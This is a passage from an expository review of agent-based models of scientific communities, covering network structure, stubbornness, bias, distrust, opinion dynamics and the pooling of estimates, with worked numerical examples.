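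The published article is more cautious. Rosenstock and colleagues wrote that their results should lower confidence "to some degree" that the effect regularly occurs in real communities, and noted that a similar effect had appeared in a different type of model and in two experiments with people. They also kept the argument about remedies, and suggested that scientists agree on how much evidence they need before they accept or reject a theory. Such an agreement would have kept the six agents in the example above from giving up B after only 40 trials.

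The argument about remedies is more convincing than the general rule about robustness. A result that holds only for hard problems can still be important, since researchers may settle the easy questions quickly and spend most of their time on the hard ones. A medical field that compares two similar drugs in small trials, for example, is not unusual. But larger trials and agreed standards of evidence would help such a field whether or not the Zollman effect occurred there, and they do not require anyone to withhold results. Their main drawback is cost. Trials in the model are free, so it cannot show when a larger study is worth the money.

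Zollman now takes a similar view. His survey says that diversity has little value in easy problems but helps in difficult ones, and that many ways of preserving it also delay agreement. Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on the problem. He also cites experiments such as Derex and Boyd's, but their participants were searching for better solutions rather than comparing two theories, so they do not directly test whether a community can abandon a good theory after a run of unlucky trials.

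### When scientists exchange arguments

In the bandit model, a result can mislead by chance but never because the experiment was faulty, so agents cannot object that, for example, a colleague used the wrong stain. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model in which such objections are possible, and *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) used a version of it to study communication.

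In the model, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each theory is a research programme represented as a tree of arguments. Scientists start at the root and discover further arguments as they move along the branches. An argument in one programme can attack an argument in another, and further research may uncover a defence. A scientist may therefore wrongly accept an argument because she has not yet found the attack on it, or wrongly reject one because she does not know of its defence.

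In the ulcer dispute, "Bacteria cause ulcers" is the root of one programme. Palmer's finding that the stomach contains no bacteria attacks it, and the earlier warning about stains defends it. A researcher who hears only about Palmer's finding will probably abandon the bacterial theory, while one who also hears the warning has a reason to continue. Better communication spreads both the attack and the defence more quickly.

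Borg and colleagues modelled scientists working on three rival theories, one of which was the best. They compared communities whose members shared everything they found about their own theory with communities whose members reported only what supported it. The open communities were much more successful. Even the secretive communities were more likely to agree on the best theory when their members had more links to one another.

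This finding is compatible with Zollman's, because the two models describe different problems. The theories in Borg and colleagues' model differ more clearly in quality than two theories with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, and Rosenstock and colleagues had already found that sparse networks offer no benefit when theories are easy to tell apart. In the argumentation model, criticism can partly replace the isolation that protects the better theory in Zollman's model, since a misleading result need not end research on a theory if scientists can find out what is wrong with the result. The argumentation model is therefore more relevant if scientists mostly go wrong through faulty methods and arguments, as Palmer did, than if they mostly go wrong through bad luck.

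Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and idealizations in agent-based models of scientific interaction*, stayed closer to the original but changed some of the assumptions in Zollman's 2010 version. Zollman's scientists switch theories as soon as the rival looks even slightly better. Real researchers have equipment, training and half-finished projects to consider, and may reasonably wait to see whether a disappointing result holds up. When Frey and Šešelja made their scientists more cautious about switching, the fully connected community did better than the less connected ones, because its members kept testing both theories long enough to learn from each other's results.

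## Stubbornness, biased reading and distrust

Frey and Šešelja's cautious scientists protect a theory by testing it for a while after the evidence seems to count against it. Less respectable traits can have the same effect, such as holding opinions so firmly that a bad result barely changes them, ignoring unwelcome results, or distrusting the people who report them. Philosophers including Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn have argued that science benefits from some stubbornness, because somebody has to defend a theory long enough for others to find out how good it is. In the bandit model, modellers can give agents one of these traits, leave everything else unchanged and count how often the community still settles on the better theory.

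### Firm opinions

In the earlier example, four successes in ten trials divided an agent's odds for theory B by 2.25, so her credence fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and she stopped testing it. A colleague with a credence of 0.9 has odds of 9. The same result reduces his odds to 4, a credence of 0.8, so he keeps testing B. He would stop only after three such results in a row. Both agents follow Bayes' rule exactly and differ only in their initial credences.

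Zollman studied firm opinions in the 2010 version of his model. In it, an agent's belief about each theory is a beta distribution, set by two numbers, α and β, that work like counts of past successes and failures. The agent expects the theory to succeed at a rate of α/(α + β). When new results arrive, she adds the successes to α and the failures to β.

The larger these numbers are at the start, the less she learns from any one batch. Suppose two agents both expect a success rate of 0.5, but the first starts with α and β both at 2 and the second with both at 3,500. After a batch with 480 successes in 1,000 trials, the first expects a rate of 0.480 and the second expects 0.4975. Zollman calls large starting values "extreme" priors, although an agent who has them may expect an ordinary success rate.

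Zollman put seven agents in a cycle, a wheel or a complete network, and drew their starting values at random between 0 and a maximum. With a maximum of 4, the cycle was the most reliable and the complete network the least, and little changed up to a maximum of 1,000. At around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. Above that, the order reversed, and the complete network eventually did best by far.

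Agents with firm opinions don't give up a theory after a few bad batches, so they no longer need a sparse network to protect them from bad luck. But some of them start out firmly wrong and need a great deal of evidence to change their minds. Zollman's two theories had success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. An agent who starts with an α of 5,000 and a β of 1,000 for the worse theory expects it to succeed 83 per cent of the time. Even if she correctly expects the better theory to succeed half the time, she will need about 2,000 batches of 1,000 trials before she rates the worse one below it. If all seven agents are testing the worse theory, this takes about 286 rounds in a complete network, where she sees seven batches per round, and 667 in a cycle, where she sees three.

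Firm opinions and sparse networks can each protect the better theory, but together they can keep a community divided. In Zollman's simulations, many sparse communities with very firm opinions had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, when he ended the runs. He therefore insisted that diversity should be transient.

Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, point out that the reversal depends on Zollman stopping the simulation after 10,000 rounds. Given enough time, the agents in every network settle on the better theory, because their firm opinions keep both theories under test. The combination therefore delays agreement rather than prevents it. But if a round represents a week's work, 10,000 rounds last more than 190 years, and a community that needs longer than that to agree has failed in practice.

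### Waiting before switching

Unlike a firm opinion, caution affects only what a scientist does, not what she believes. Frey and Šešelja's simulated scientists revise their beliefs in the normal way after every result they see, but they do not immediately act on a small change of opinion. Frey and Šešelja tried two forms of caution. In one, a scientist leaves her theory only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds. In the other, she treats the theories as equally good unless the rival's success rate seems at least 0.1 higher.

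Frey and Šešelja also let the theories develop, starting from success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. Every 100 rounds, the better theory's rate moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 1, and the worse theory's rate moves towards 0 in the same way. Every community therefore finds the better theory in the end, but some take longer than others. The cycle was faster than the complete network only when scientists showed neither form of caution.

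Frey and Šešelja then selected runs that resembled the ulcer case, with scientists working on both theories at the start, and measured how long the whole community stayed with the worse theory. The cycle kept its advantage on this measure even when scientists waited ten rounds before switching. However, the results suggested that caution could shorten a mistaken consensus more than a change of network could. When scientists required a margin of 0.1, no community agreed on the worse theory.

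These theories develop so slowly that their success rates take more than 10,000 rounds to differ by 0.1. Until then, because of the margin, a scientist who is working on the worse theory and has estimated both rates correctly has no reason to leave it. Zollman would have stopped the simulation by that point and counted a divided community as a failure.

### Ignoring unwelcome results

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust information that fits one's beliefs and to resist information that does not. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) shows that it can make a community more reliable, although psychologists usually treat it as a fault in individual reasoning.

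Their agents choose between theories with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. In each round, every agent runs 1,000 trials of the theory she prefers and reports the result to everyone. She always accepts her own results. When a colleague reports a result, she works out λ, the probability of exactly that result if her current beliefs are right, and accepts it with probability λᵗ. A higher t means a stronger bias, and if t is 0, she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result with a probability of 0.56 when t is 0.25, 0.32 when t is 0.5, and 0.18 when t is 0.75.

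Gabriel and O'Connor ran each setting 1,000 times, with values of t from 0 to 0.75. The stronger the bias, the more often the community settled on the better theory, whatever the size of the group. Biased agents who favour the better theory need more unfavourable evidence before they give it up, so someone is usually still testing it when its results improve. Biased communities also take longer to agree. All the unbiased communities reached consensus within 10,000 rounds, but at the highest value of t a few per cent were still divided after 30,000.

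Biased agents in this model favour results that fit their beliefs, but they also ignore most of what their colleagues report, whatever the result. This is because 1,000 trials have so many possible outcomes that even the most likely one is improbable. An agent who is certain that a theory succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only 2.5 per cent. If t is 0.5, she accepts a report of 500 successes about 16 per cent of the time and a report of 470 about 6 per cent of the time. Part of the benefit of bias may therefore come from hearing less, as in Zollman's sparse networks.

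Another version of the rule is less open to this objection. In it, agents considered only which theory a result supported, and the more confident they were in that theory, the more likely they were to accept the result. An agent who was nearly sure of one theory therefore accepted most results that supported it. Bias still made communities more reliable, which suggests that selective reading can help. A comparison with agents who ignore the same share of results at random would show how much of the benefit comes from the selection.

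The effect also depends on how difficult the problem is. The two theories in Gabriel and O'Connor's model differ by only 0.001, which is where Rosenstock and colleagues found the clearest benefit from sparse networks. On easier problems, most communities find the better theory anyway, and bias does little except delay them. Gabriel and O'Connor defend the small difference because choosing between two options is relatively easy, so modellers have to make the choice harder if it is to represent problems that people struggle to solve.

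In their earlier work, Gabriel and O'Connor found that bias does harm when agents always reject results that seem too improbable, rather than occasionally accepting them. An agent who prefers the worse theory may then find good results for the better one so implausible that she never accepts any. Some communities split permanently into two camps. When agents were very strict about what they accepted, fewer ended up with the right belief than in communities without bias.

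Gabriel and O'Connor describe this as too much confirmation bias, but the two rules also differ in kind. If every result has some chance of acceptance, agents will eventually accept evidence for the better theory as long as someone keeps testing it, but if they are certain to reject some results, more evidence of the same sort may never help. An observer could easily confuse the two situations, because a community that will agree after 20,000 rounds may look just as divided after 1,000 as one that will never agree.

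It is also hard to tell from outside whether real people who resist evidence are being irrational. Gabriel and O'Connor give the example of someone who rejects data on vaccine safety because she has good reason to distrust the medical establishment. The agents in their model have no such reason, since every report they receive is honest. The model therefore shows that a group can benefit from irrational resistance, but not how often real groups do.

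### Distrust between social groups

Scientists may also discount a result because of who reports it. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe a model by Fazelpour and Steel of a community with two social groups that distrust each other. Agents give full weight to results from their own group and less to results from the other. If that lower weight is 0.1, the other group's report of 480 successes in 1,000 trials counts as 48 successes in 100. For an agent whose α and β are both 500, the report would lower the expected success rate from 0.5 to 0.490 if it came from her own group, but only to 0.498 if it came from the other.

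Fazelpour and Steel found that moderate distrust between two groups improved learning, because misleading results had less influence from one group to the other and the community tested both theories for longer. Very strong distrust made the community less likely to agree within the simulated period. The groups did not differ in their ideas or ways of reasoning, so social diversity helped in this model only by slowing the spread of results.

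In a second model, agents felt pressure to do what other members of their own group were doing. Fazelpour and Rubin, in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, give the rule:

value of an option = (1 − κ) × expected success rate + κ × share of neighbours who are in the agent's group and chose that option last time

The number κ is the strength of the pressure. Neighbours from the other group exert no pressure, but they still count in the total when the agent calculates the share, so they weaken the pressure from her own group.

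Suppose an agent correctly expects theory B to succeed at a rate of 0.5 and theory A at 0.499. Six of her ten neighbours chose A last time and four chose B, and κ is 0.007. If all ten are in her group, conformity adds 0.0042 to the value of A and 0.0028 to the value of B. This difference of 0.0014 is larger than B's advantage of about 0.001, so she chooses A against her own judgement. If her group includes only three of the neighbours who chose A and two of those who chose B, the difference shrinks to 0.0007 and she chooses B.

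Fazelpour and Steel found that mixed communities learned better than uniform ones when the pressure to conform was mild. However, conformity made both kinds of community less reliable, and diversity only reduced the damage. The result therefore does not show that a mixed community would outperform a uniform one whose members felt free to disagree.

The benefit also depends on people from different groups actually mixing. Fazelpour and Rubin studied homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, in communities with two equal groups of 20. They compared networks in which links formed regardless of group with networks in which links within a group were two or eight times as likely as links between groups. The overall density of links was the same. This table shows how often everyone ended up pursuing the better theory when κ was 0.004:

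| How agents weighed other people's results | Links regardless of group | Links within a group twice as likely | Links within a group eight times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's in full | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| The other group's at one tenth | 84% | 62% | 45% |
| By how often the other person had made the same choice | 94% | 85% | 63% |

Homophily made conformity much more harmful. An agent surrounded by her own group feels almost the full pressure to conform, and if she also discounts the other group's results, she has little chance of learning that its theory is better. The two groups often settled on different theories. Without conformity, homophily hardly affected how often communities found the better theory, but helped them find it sooner.

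Fazelpour and Rubin also found that distrust between groups made fully connected communities more reliable, as Fazelpour and Steel had reported, but had almost no effect where agents already had few links. Fazelpour and Rubin therefore warn against assuming that a benefit from diversity in a small experimental group, where everyone talks to everyone, will also appear in a large scientific community.

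### Listening without being heard

Distrust is often one-sided. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, cites research on law schools in which women reported that colleagues overlooked their suggestions until a man repeated them. In her main model, members of a dominant group ignore all evidence from a marginalised group, while members of the marginalised group learn from everyone. The model is otherwise like Zollman's original, with 3 to 18 agents in a complete network.

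The marginalised group settled on the better theory more often and sooner than the dominant group. Except on easy problems, it was also right more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone. More information can't explain this second advantage, because members of the marginalised group see results from as many people as members of that community do.

Marginalised agents can benefit when the dominant group ignores their results, because the dominant group may then keep testing a theory it would otherwise have dropped. Suppose 12 of 18 agents are dominant and the new theory has an unlucky start. If all 18 shared their results, they would all see every bad result and might all drop the theory at once. When the dominant agents see only one another's results, they see fewer bad ones, so some of them may keep testing the theory. Marginalised agents who have dropped it still receive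 those results and can return to it.

The dominant group learns nothing from the marginalised agents' results, so it learns as if it were a separate, smaller community. Both the dominant group and the community as a whole found the better theory less often than an open community did. Some runs ended in a permanent split, with the marginalised agents right and the dominant agents wrong. The opposite split can't last, because the marginalised agents would see the dominant group's results with the better theory and learn from them.

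Wu also tried a milder version, in which dominant agents discounted the marginalised group's evidence instead of ignoring it. Both groups then found the better theory equally often, although the marginalised group still found it sooner. As with confirmation bias, the lasting split appeared only when some evidence had no effect.

Wu's main model assumes that the marginalised group can see all of the dominant group's evidence, which often isn't true of people excluded from a profession. In another version, agents had more links within their own group. When members of both groups had the same number of links, the marginalised group was still right more often, but usually took longer than the dominant group to reach the right answer. Wu acknowledges that the models do not apply to marginalised groups that have no access to the dominant group's evidence.

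### Distrust of people who disagree

Some agents distrust colleagues for holding different beliefs rather than for belonging to a different social group. In O'Connor and Weatherall's (2018) model, agents trust evidence more when it comes from people whose beliefs are similar to their own. According to Wu and O'Connor, O'Connor and Weatherall found that this distrust harms group learning and can divide a community permanently.

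The contrast with Fazelpour and Steel's result makes sense given whose evidence each kind of distrust excludes. Members of a social group may start out with a range of opinions, so an agent who listens only to her own group can still hear from people who are testing each theory. But an agent who listens only to people who agree with her loses the evidence that could correct her. Her distrust may also grow over time, because good results for the better theory can widen the gap between the two sides. Supporters accept the results and become more confident, while sceptics discount them and change their minds less. The sceptics then have even less reason to trust the next result.

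Fazelpour and Rubin compared the two kinds of distrust. In one version, an agent's trust in a neighbour was the share of past rounds in which the two had chosen the same theory. In sparse random networks of ten agents, without pressure to conform, 32 per cent of runs ended with the community permanently split into camps. When agents distrusted the other social group instead, only 4 per cent did. With 12 agents, the figures were 26 and 3 per cent. Fazelpour and Rubin suggest that in small networks, where agents have few neighbours, they can soon be left with evidence only from neighbours who agree with them.

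But distrust of people who disagree can also help. It made fully connected communities more reliable, and under pressure to conform, communities with this kind of distrust did slightly better than fully trusting ones (last row of the table). Fazelpour and Rubin's explanation is that an agent who privately disagrees with her own group can discount its evidence and learn from like-minded people in the other group.

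A community may also remain divided because some members never change their minds. Holman and Bruner (2015) studied agents with a permanent bias, and Wu and O'Connor note that such agents may prevent a group from agreeing. How serious this is depends on the measure of success. If nine out of ten agents have moved to the better theory and one refuses, the community has not reached consensus, but almost everyone is right. The damage is greater if the tenth agent also produces biased results and the others take them at face value.

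Lasting loyalty to a theory doesn't have to cause such problems. The partisans described by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues keep alternative theories under investigation, but they test their favourites less and less often, so they don't permanently divide the community's effort.

### The price of delay

Whenever delay helped in these models, at least one agent kept testing the better theory, and the results still had some influence on the agents who doubted it. Delay did lasting harm when agents stopped responding to those results altogether, as they did under Gabriel and O'Connor's stricter rule and in Wu's main model.

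Even a delay that ends in the right consensus may not be worthwhile. Suppose ten agents choose between theories with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, and each runs 1,000 trials per round. An agent using the worse theory gets one fewer success per round on average. A quick community agrees at once and is right 90 per cent of the time. A stubborn community is split evenly between the theories for a period and is then right 95 per cent of the time.

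During that period, the stubborn community loses five successes per round, while the quick one loses one on average. Afterwards, the stubborn community loses an average of half a success per round, and the quick one still loses one. The stubborn community therefore falls four successes further behind in each round it is divided and regains half a success in each later round, so it must use its chosen theory for eight rounds to make up for each divided one. Gabriel and O'Connor similarly distinguish groups that need a decent option soon, which would do better with less stubbornness, from groups that care about long-term results.

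The people harmed by a delay may not be those who benefit from it. If the theories are medical treatments, doctors who hold out give their patients the worse treatment, and later patients benefit if the delay leads the profession to a better choice. In Wu's main model, the dominant group suffers most of the harm from its own refusal to listen. She found a similar pattern among industrial scientists who read other people's research but keep their own results secret, except that the harm falls on the scientists who share.

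Wu measures only how often and how soon agents find the better theory, and how often they choose it while still learning. Outside the model, a marginalised group can be right and still lose out if nobody acts on what it knows. Fazelpour and Rubin cite a 2020 study of real researchers by Hofstra and colleagues, which found that members of minority groups were more likely to produce innovative ideas, but that other researchers were less likely to take those ideas up.

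## Pooling judgements and reaching consensus

A group can include people who know the right answer and still settle on the wrong one, so how it combines opinions matters as well as how it searches. In a search, one person's discovery can be enough, because colleagues can try it and see that it works better. But when a panel of experts estimates how many people a disease will infect next year, a member who happens to be right can't prove it yet, so the panel has to combine good estimates with bad ones.

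Diversity helps such a panel by leading its members to make different errors, so that the errors cancel. This differs from its role in a searching community, which needs someone to test the best option.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 4, 8 and 12, and the true value is 9. Their average is 8, which has a squared error of 1. The experts' own squared errors are 25, 1 and 9, or 11.67 on average. An identity gives the exact size of the improvement:

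squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. Here the distances are 4, 0 and 4, so the variance is 10.67, and 11.67 − 10.67 = 1.

The identity is Hong and Page's other theorem, the one about averaged estimates, and it holds for any set of numbers. Each expert's error is the difference between her estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Across the group, the products add up to zero because differences from an average always do.

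Since a variance can't be negative, the average never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. It is tempting to conclude that a group should add as much diversity as it can. But a new member changes both terms on the right-hand side, as the table shows for two possible newcomers:

| Estimates (truth = 9) | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
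|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12 | 8 | 11.67 | 10.67 | 1 |
| 4, 8, 12, 13 | 9.25 | 12.75 | 12.69 | 0.06 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 6 | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Both newcomers raise the variance, and both have larger squared errors than the original members had on average. The one who says 13 helps because the group's average was too low, while the one who says 0 hurts by lowering it further. The group can't tell which kind of newcomer it has without knowing the true value.

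Adding more people doesn't correct a group's error if most of them err in the same direction. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) write in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that the usual statistical explanation of why crowds do well assumes that people are right on average and that their errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other.

### Majority votes and correlated errors

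The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about votes in 1785. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 0.7 chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right with a probability of 0.343, and exactly two are right with a probability of 0.441, so the majority is right with a probability of 0.784. With nine such voters, that probability rises to about 0.90. But if each voter has only a 0.4 chance of being right, a majority of three is right with a probability of about 0.35, and adding voters lowers it further.

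The calculation depends on the voters judging independently. If two of the three copy the third, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter. Most real groups fall between independence and copying, because their members have had similar training and read the same papers, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Averaging estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If n equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 9/5.8, or about 1.6. Adding more people hardly helps, since the value can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would make the same nine estimates worth five. The correlation r is between people's errors over many questions. Accurate people's answers will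 be correlated even if their errors are not, because the answers all follow the truth.

A less accurate colleague can therefore be the better choice. Suppose an expert's errors average zero and have a variance of 1. Averaging her estimates with those of an equally accurate colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with hers reduces the variance to 0.8. Averaging them with those of a colleague whose errors have a variance of 1.5 but are independent of hers reduces it to 0.625.

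### Listening to people who nearly agree

These calculations treat opinions as fixed, but researchers change their minds when they hear what others think. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, examined when this leads a group to consensus and when the group splits. In their model, each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of a drug's success rate. In every round, each agent adopts the average of her own opinion and all others within a certain distance of it.

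Suppose five scientists hold opinions of 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.60 and 0.68, and in each round everyone averages her own opinion with all those within 0.1 of it. After one round their opinions are 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.64 and 0.64. After two rounds the first three agree on 0.18, and the other two remain at 0.64. The two groups are too far apart to influence each other, so the disagreement is permanent even though every scientist compromised with everyone she was willing to listen to.

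In a later version, agents also respond to evidence about the true value:

new opinion = w × average of nearby opinions + (1 − w) × true value

The agents do not know the true value. The last term represents the pull of their evidence, and w is the weight they give to opinions rather than evidence. If the true value is 0.75 and w is 0.5, the camps at 0.18 and 0.64 move to about 0.68 and 0.74 within three rounds. They are then close enough to listen to each other again, and all five scientists converge on the true value.

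In *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, Hegselmann and Krause (2006) proved that under fairly weak conditions a group will reach a consensus on the truth if every member gives the evidence some weight, however small. They also proved that under certain conditions a single truth-seeker can lead the whole group to the truth, even if nobody else looks at the evidence.

In an example with two people, a truth-seeker starts at 0.50, her colleague, who only averages opinions, starts at 0.45, and the truth is again 0.75. If her w is 0.5, she moves to 0.61 in the first round while he moves to 0.475. The gap is now more than 0.1, so he stops listening to her and stays at 0.475 permanently. If her w is 0.9, she moves only to 0.5025 and he continues to listen. She then draws him towards the truth in small steps, and after about 65 rounds their average opinion is within 0.01 of it. In a larger group,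 she can influence people whose opinions are far from hers if a chain of people, each close enough in opinion to listen to the next, connects them to her and does not break as she moves.

The result also depends on how good the truth-seekers' access to the truth is. *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* compares two ways of modelling that access and reports that, when access was more restricted, increasing the share of truth-seekers did little to help the society reach the truth. The rule also doesn't require the value that attracts the truth-seeker to be true. If 0.75 were a false figure from the drug's manufacturer, one agent who kept responding to it could lead the others to it in the same way.

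### Splitting the difference with noisy data

Philosophers disagree about what a scientist should do when an equally competent colleague with the same evidence reaches a different conclusion. On the conciliatory view, she should move towards the colleague's opinion, and on the steadfast view, she may keep her own. In 2010 Igor Douven compared the long-run effects of these policies in a version of Hegselmann and Krause's model with measurement error, where the evidence pulls each agent towards a value slightly above or below the truth.

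*Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics* (Douven and Kelp, 2011) illustrates the result with 25 agents whose data are off by up to 0.2 in either direction. Steadfast agents ignored other opinions and weighted their own previous opinion and the new data equally. Conciliatory agents averaged their opinions with all those within 0.1 of their own and gave this average a weight of 0.9. The steadfast agents got fairly close to the truth sooner, but the conciliatory ones ended up closer. Douven concluded that the right response to disagreement depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

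However, the two groups differed in two respects, whether they listened to colleagues and how much weight they gave to new data. The update rule makes it possible to work out the typical long-run error for all four combinations, if we assume that agents who listen to anyone listen to everyone:

| Weight on existing opinions | Agents ignore colleagues | Agents average with all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
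| 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

Douven compared the top left of this table with the bottom right. Most of the gain in accuracy, and the loss of speed, come from giving less weight to each new piece of noisy data, which an agent can do by herself. With a weight of 0.5 on existing opinions, the expected distance from the truth halves in every round, and with 0.9 it shrinks by only a tenth, whether or not agents listen to each other. At a given weight, averaging made agents more accurate without slowing them down.

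Justin, Šešelja and colleagues object in *The Mix Matters* that the results depend strongly on this weight, and that the literature on disagreement gives little reason to choose these values. They also point out that Douven's agents rely too heavily on recent evidence. A steadfast agent with a weight of 0.5 counts a result from five rounds ago one thirty-second as much as the latest one. If she averaged all her data instead, her typical error after 50 rounds would be about 0.016, nearly as low as the conciliatory group's.

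### Agreeing on a theory without all testing it

Justin and colleagues' main objection is that the agents in Douven's model don't choose what to investigate. They all receive the same kind of evidence whatever they believe. In a bandit problem, a community that agrees too soon may stop collecting the evidence that would correct it.

They therefore simulated fully connected groups of 3 to 12 agents who chose between theories with success rates of 0.501 and 0.500. Each agent ran 1,000 trials per round, and the group shared first the data and then their estimates of the success rates. Steadfast agents ignored the others' estimates. One kind of conciliatory agent adopted the group's average estimate. Another kept her own estimate but became less sure of it, so new data would change it more easily.

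Justin and colleagues combined each policy with different rules for choosing what to test, and ran each combination 1,000 times:

- When agents always tested the theory they thought better, both kinds of conciliatory agent found the better theory significantly less often than steadfast agents did, because they soon all tested the same theory.
- When agents tested the other theory 0.5 per cent of the time, conciliatory and steadfast groups did equally well.
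- When agents waited ten rounds before switching, like Frey and Šešelja's cautious scientists, all groups improved, but steadfast ones still did best. With a wait of 50 rounds the gap was small. In groups of ten, conciliatory agents found the better theory in 93.1 per cent of runs and steadfast ones in 95.7 per cent.

Over 10,000 rounds, even an exploration rate of 0.5 per cent gives a group of ten about 500 batches of data on the theory it considers worse. Those batches contain half a million trials, enough to estimate the theory's success rate to within about 0.0007, which is less than the 0.001 difference between the theories.

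Conciliation has little chance to help in these simulations. Justin and colleagues tested only fully connected groups, where everyone has already seen all the data, so the agents disagree only because they started with different random opinions. In a sparse network, a colleague's opinion would also reflect results that an agent had not seen, so averaging opinions could pass on useful information.

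Their distinction between what scientists believe and what they investigate is still useful in the wider debate. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt use the dispute over the fossil human *Homo floresiensis* to argue that disagreement is valuable because it leads scientists to look for new evidence and examine existing evidence more closely. Justin and colleagues reply that these benefits come from continuing to investigate a hypothesis, which a scientist can do without being confident that it is true. How easily she can do so depends on the field. A second line of research may be affordable in cognitive psychology but far too expensive in experimental physics, and a doctor may have no right to give patients a treatment she believes is much worse.

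### Evidence, opinions and verdicts

Models of communication disagree partly because their agents communicate different things. Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compared three of them in one simulation. Ten agents try to decide whether a hypothesis is true, which it always is. In each of 100 rounds, every agent carries out a test that gives the right answer with a fixed probability, between 0.51 and 0.9. The simulation then follows the same agents, with the same test results, under four rules:

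- **No communication.** Agents rely on their own results.
- **Sharing evidence.** Each agent passes her latest result to her neighbours, who treat it as their own.
- **Averaging beliefs.** An agent's credence is halfway between what her own results support and the average credence of her neighbours.
- **Testimony.** Each agent says only whether she thinks the hypothesis is true, and her neighbours count this as one more test result.

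When agents interpreted the results correctly, sharing evidence worked best and averaging came second. Both did better than no communication. Testimony did worst, and was the only rule that led whole groups to agree that the hypothesis was false.

Suppose ten agents are testing a true hypothesis, all hear one another, and each test is right 60 per cent of the time. There is about a 17 per cent chance that at least six of the first ten results will be misleading. If exactly six are, those six agents say "false" and the other four say "true". Every agent then counts six points against the hypothesis and four in favour, so all ten now think it is false. In the next round, each agent gets one new result but hears nine colleagues say "false" again. Neither that result nor her later ones can outweigh what she hears from her colleagues.

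If the ten agents had shared their results instead, the same bad start would have lowered everyone's credence from 0.5 to 0.31, but ten new results would have arrived in the next round, most of them probably correct. Sharing doesn't harm unbiased agents here because, unlike in a bandit problem, the evidence never stops arriving.

Assaad concludes that yes-or-no statements are too crude a model of how scientists communicate. But the agents who hear testimony also mistakenly count an unchanged opinion as new evidence every time they hear it. A version in which agents reported their verdict only once would show how much of the damage comes from repetition.

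When Assaad gave each agent a random tendency to overrate or underrate support for the hypothesis, the ranking of the methods changed. On hard problems, sharing evidence did worse than no communication, and averaging did best. The strongest negative bias multiplies an agent's odds for the hypothesis by about 0.9 with every result. If tests are right 51 per cent of the time, a favourable result should multiply the odds by 1.04, but for this agent it lowers them. She therefore becomes surer that the hypothesis is false as she sees more results. On average, this happens whenever tests are right less than about 61 per cent of the time.

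Averaging helps because some agents are biased against the hypothesis and others in favour of it, so their errors partly cancel. Assaad drew the biases evenly from both sides of zero. If a whole field underrated the same kind of evidence, the average would be biased too.

### Does discussion improve an average?

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and their colleagues asked 144 people simple factual questions. They report that even mild social influence made the estimates less diverse without making the group more accurate. It also made people more confident and left the truth nearer the edge of the range of estimates.

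Suppose, for example, that the three experts from earlier hear each other's estimates and move from 4, 8 and 12 to 7, 8 and 9. Each is now at least as close to the truth as before, and their average squared error has fallen from 11.67 to 1.67. But their average is still 8, and its squared error is still 1 because the variance of the estimates has also fallen by 10. An outsider who saw only the new estimates would think the answer was almost certainly between 7 and 9, although the true value of 9 is at the edge of that range.

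In an experiment, people's estimates can therefore become more accurate after they see each other's, even if the group's average does not. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six people estimated proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that seeing other people's estimates made a group's average estimate more accurate in decentralised networks but could make it less accurate in centralised ones. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, in which everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised network, in which one person was connected to everyone else, or a control group without contact.

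Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tendency of people with more accurate estimates to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 9 and three experts estimate 8, 12 and 4. If the first keeps that estimate, the second moves to 11 and the third moves to 6, the average rises from 8 to 8.33. In a centralised network, everyone moves towards the central person's estimate, whether or not it is accurate. If the central expert is the one who said 4 and the others move halfway towards her estimate, the average falls from 8 to 6.

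Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Simple models of repeated averaging support this up to a point. Well-connected people have too much influence in these models because others count their opinions again in every round. Zollman explains that equal connections are best if everyone is equally reliable, but that otherwise more reliable people should have more connections. But in a 2015 experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, a network of mostly local links did better than a fully connected network, which the models predict should be among the best.

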